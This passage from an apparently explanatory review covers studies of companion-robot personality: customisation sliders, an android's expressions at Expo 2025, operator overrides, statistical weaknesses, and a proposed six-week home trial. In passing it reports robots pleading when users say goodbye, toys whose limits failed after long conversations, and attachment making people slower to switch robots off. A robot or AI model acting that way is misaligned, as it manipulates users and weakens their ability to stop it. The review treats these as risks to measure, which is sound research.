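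Part of that last result may be due to chance. The baseline group started with the highest average on all three scales, and groups with unusually high or low starting scores tend to move toward the average when measured again. The enjoyment ratings do not have this problem. They suggest that the competent, unemotional character people expect from a robot may be the least enjoyable option, at least for a half-hour visit.

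However, one personality may not suit everyone. Less extraverted people gained more confidence about improving their mental health from the extraverted robot, while very extraverted people gained almost none. This result is worth testing in a larger study, but with about 22 people per robot, it doesn't yet justify matching robots to owners.

### What happens when users set the personality

*Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency*, a 2025 study of how people program robots, found that people who controlled a robot's behaviour in fine detail saw it less as an autonomous, intelligent social being than people who made only high-level adjustments. Alex Wuqi Zhang, who led the well-being study, got the idea from a scene in the film *Interstellar* in which an astronaut adjusts the humour and honesty settings of his robot, TARS. He says in the University of Chicago's *More Control,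 Less Connection* that he found the scene "jarring" because the robot had such a strong social presence.

*Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether even personality sliders, a very high-level form of adjustment, change how people see a robot. In the study, 79 museum visitors each planned a party with either a Nao or a TurtleBot, which is a small wheeled platform with an arm and no face. About half the visitors could set each Big Five trait to low, middle or high before the main conversation and again halfway through. The others never saw the sliders and talked to a robot with every trait set to the middle.

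The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in ratings that customisation accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors in the analysis. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

| Rating | Customisable | Fixed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social human-likeness | 3.87 | 4.64 | 0.097 |
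| Authenticity | 4.09 | 5.40 | 0.191 |
| Agency | 5.14 | 5.96 | 0.099 |
| Rapport | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.059 |

These averages combine different results for the two robots. With the Nao, customisation reduced social human-likeness from 5.13 to 3.60 (effect size 0.237) and agency from 6.49 to 5.05 (0.266). With the TurtleBot, neither fell significantly, though the evidence that agency fell more for the Nao than for the TurtleBot is borderline (p = 0.053). Rapport with the TurtleBot rose from 4.72 to 6.05 (0.315). Authenticity fell about equally with both robots.

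Zhang and colleagues think that a humanoid already seems to be somebody, so changing its character feels intrusive, whereas customising a machine on wheels gives it a character it did not have. Participants' comments fit this idea. One person with a customisable Nao wrote that "it felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me". Another, with a TurtleBot, compared setting the sliders to choosing the traits of a partner.

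The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of choosing a personality from the effect of the personality chosen. All but one of the 39 people with sliders changed a setting before the main conversation, so they talked to robots with different personalities from the fixed one. If many of them chose a very chatty robot, its chattiness could have made it seem less authentic. The people with sliders also left the room to use them, while the others had no break. A fairer comparison would give each person without sliders the settings chosen by someone who had them.

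Zhang and colleagues found that people who could set the robot's personality saw it as less of a social being. Having this control had no significant effect on enjoyment, attachment, the wish to use the robot again, or RoSAS warmth and competence.

Whether lower perceived agency is a drawback depends on what the robot is for. A companion may lose some of its appeal. But in the Mastermind experiment, people took longest to switch off the robot that seemed most intelligent and agreeable. An owner who has just moved a slider from "reserved" to "talkative" might find it easier to switch the robot off, because she has seen that its character is a setting. Nobody has tested this, but it is worth testing because, if it is true, a visible settings menu would be useful as a safety feature.

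People also changed their preferences between the two rounds of settings, lowering extraversion and agreeableness a little and raising neuroticism. The researchers suggest that experience made people want a more emotionally complex robot. People may instead have overdone the first settings and then corrected them. Either way, the settings an owner chooses on the day of purchase are a poor guide to what they will want later.

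### Telling a robot what to feel

Users can also give more or less detailed instructions when they control a robot's emotion. For *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, Fujii, Ishi and colleagues (2025) took Nikola, an android that looks like a boy of about 13, to Expo 2025 in Osaka for a week. Its face has 29 actuators, and the researchers gave it 63 expressions, including some for physical states such as pain. Visitors described a situation, GPT-4o picked three fitting emotion labels, and Nikola showed an expression for one of them.

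The researchers analysed the 327 participants, out of 624, whose conversations ran smoothly. Of these, 200 described only situations, such as being about to be late for school, while the other 127 named a feeling at least once, such as being happy after winning the lottery. After the conversations, everyone answered three questions on a four-point scale.

| Statement | Situation only | Feeling named |
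|---|---|---|
| "The robot responded appropriately to what I said." | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| "The robot expressed emotions towards me." | 3.60 | 3.45 |
| "The robot empathized with my feelings." | 3.40 | 3.28 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. Fujii and colleagues argue that people who leave the feeling out see the robot as having worked it out for itself. This would match Zhang's finding that robots seem to have more agency when they are controlled in less detail.

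The effects are small, though. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person who described only situations is 11 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the higher rating for emotional expression (ignoring ties). Both results are also significant only in one-sided tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction alone. Two-sided tests would put both p-values just above the usual threshold. And visitors chose their own wording, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

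A simpler explanation is also possible: a user who asks for a happy face can see at once if the robot gets it wrong, whereas many expressions would suit a boy who is late for school.

### When users know about an override or see one

The Nikola study includes something close to a visible override. After each expression, Nikola asked for the visitor's opinion and tried another expression if the visitor disliked it. The 151 people who rejected at least one expression rated the robot's responses as less appropriate than the rest did (3.18 versus 3.42), and also rated its emotional expression and empathy lower.

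Visitors who overrode the robot had just seen a face they considered wrong, which could explain their lower ratings, so the ratings don't show that overriding itself worsens people's opinion of a robot. Other failures were associated with larger drops. People whom Nikola could not hear in time, or who could not think of a situation, gave 2.93 for appropriateness, compared with 3.51 for everyone else. A second attempt at an expression may have raised some ratings, but the study cannot show this because everyone who saw a bad expression had the chance to reject it.

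Some visitors wanted finer control and asked Nikola to change one part of its face. The software could only replace the whole expression.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about known operators from a survey on household robots. The survey asked people how much control they felt they would have with each of four kinds of robot: one that acts alone, one that the user has programmed, one that a third party steers remotely, and one that the user steers. This is different from how much agency people see in the robot.

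Users still largely felt in control of a robot they had programmed, even though it then acted by itself. They felt less in control when a third party was involved, and their preferences depended on whether they trusted the operator. When a mistake could be dangerous, as in making a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that gave them control.

This suggests that owners of companion robots would accept an operator more readily if they knew who the operator was and had set the robot's rules themselves. But the people in the survey were judging descriptions, and they might react differently if a stranger took over a robot in the middle of a conversation.

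There seems to be no experiment in which users talk to a robot, watch an operator step in, and then rate the robot. Researchers usually hide the operator. Of the studies that Robert and colleagues reviewed, 24 used a hidden person to control the robot and only 10 let it respond autonomously. Wang and colleagues found that hidden operators remain common in studies of robots with language models.

The well-being study also had an operator, who approved every sentence before the robot spoke and intervened at most once per hundred sentences. The paper does not mention telling participants about this. Participants therefore rated a robot whose worst sentences had been filtered out, and the ratings do not show whether people would like it as much if they knew about the filtering.

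### How much weight the results can bear

The studies reviewed by Robert and colleagues had a median of 36 participants. A study of that size, split into two groups of 18, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. The effect of agreeableness on liking is larger than that, so small studies can find it. Detecting an effect as small as the one on Nikola's appropriateness, about a quarter of a standard deviation, with the same chance takes around 270 people per group.

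Small studies also tend to overestimate effects when they are selected for publication by statistical significance. Suppose a new personality raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations. With 18 people per group, the result is significant only if the measured difference is at least 0.68 standard deviations. If journals mostly publish significant results, most published studies will therefore report an effect more than twice its true size.

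*A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) found only 18 studies, which used a variety of scales. One study of 114 people found that extraverted people accept health-care robots more readily, while studies of 17 and 11 people found no significant effect. These results may not conflict, because the small studies could easily have missed a real difference.

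Only one of the 18 studies treated the robot's perceived personality as an outcome. The other studies of robot personality could show that one version worked better than another, but not necessarily that users saw the intended trait.

The recent experiments are better in some respects. Zhang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for the slider study and report that one failed, since people did not choose more uniform personalities for the humanoid. Becker and colleagues state plainly that motivation did not change. Still, the slider study measured many outcomes, and results like its overall effect on rapport (p = 0.044) often fail to replicate. The effect on rapport with the TurtleBot (p < 0.001) is much more reliable.

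A more serious weakness is that the studies were short. Nikola's visitors spent about four minutes with it, and NICO's drawing partners about a quarter of an hour. Wang and colleagues describe most evidence on robots with language models as "snapshot" observations, which provide little information about engagement once the novelty fades. People who enjoy a snarky art teacher for 12 drawings may find it unbearable after a month, or they may come to enjoy one they disliked at first. Even the Disney study, in which people met the robot repeatedly, lasted only four days.

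Ratings of videos or transcripts save money but can mislead. Readers of Becker's text conversation judged the rude character less agreeable and less conscientious, but the difference in conscientiousness disappeared when people met the robot. A maker who relied on the transcript would have wrongly expected the rude robot to seem less conscientious. The tasks also differed, so the robot's body may not be the only reason for the change.

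Users can also perceive personality changes that didn't happen. In the slider study, people whose robot kept the same settings throughout gave the change in its personality an average rating of 24, compared with 43 among people who could alter the robot. If a company asked owners whether an update had changed their robot, some would say it had even if the update had done nothing.

### A test over six weeks

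A better test would run in homes, last long enough for the novelty to fade, and compare what owners report with what the robot did. For example, researchers could give 120 adults the same model of talking robot for six weeks. Half would set its personality with sliders, and each of the others would get the settings chosen by one person in the first group, which would remove the main flaw in the slider study. With 60 people per group, researchers could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation.

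To measure consistency, the software would log the robot's words, expressions and movements, with the owner's consent. Raters would score a mix of samples from the first and last weeks without knowing the dates. Owners would rate the robot's personality with the TIPI after weeks one, three and six. Both measures are needed, as the possible combinations of results show.

| | Owner's rating is stable | Owner's rating changes |
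|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour is stable | The character is consistent and looks it | Novelty has faded, or the owner has changed |
| Logged behaviour changes | The robot drifts and the owner does not notice | The robot drifts and the owner notices |

A manufacturer would need a different remedy in each case. Retuning the model would not help if the owner had got bored.

Each owner would test the robot's limits once a week by following a short script, for example saying goodbye, insulting the robot or asking whom to vote for. Some tests should come after half an hour of conversation, because several toys' limits failed only then. If every script included a goodbye, the researchers would have 720 goodbyes. If the robot never pleaded, and the tests were independent, the researchers could be 95% confident that it pleads at fewer than about 0.4% of goodbyes. At one goodbye a night, that could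 still mean a plea about every eight months.

To test the override, the researchers would occasionally tell the owner by phone to stop the robot at once. They would record how long the owner takes to press the button and how long the robot then takes to become silent, still and neutral. Each time, the robot would look either content or sad, chosen at random. If owners hesitate longer over the sad face in week six than in week one, attachment is making the robot harder to stop, an effect that none of the laboratory experiments could have shown.

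The test could also include the missing experiment on operators. All owners would know from the start that a named person may step in, and when she can watch or listen. In a random half of the homes, she would openly replace one of the robot's expressions in week four, while the robot says that she has changed it. Comparing ratings of trust and agency before and after, in both halves, would show how seeing an override affects people's opinion of the robot.

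Having to insult the robot every week may make owners pity it, which could affect their ratings. Owners should therefore fill in each questionnaire before following that week's script, and a few homes should skip the scripts altogether. Some owners will stop using the robot after ten days. The researchers would have to keep asking them for ratings, because otherwise the week-six averages would come only from owners who still liked it.

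The researchers should publish separate pass marks for consistency, limits and override before delivering the first robot. With a single combined score, a charming robot could pass even if its stop button took nine seconds to work.
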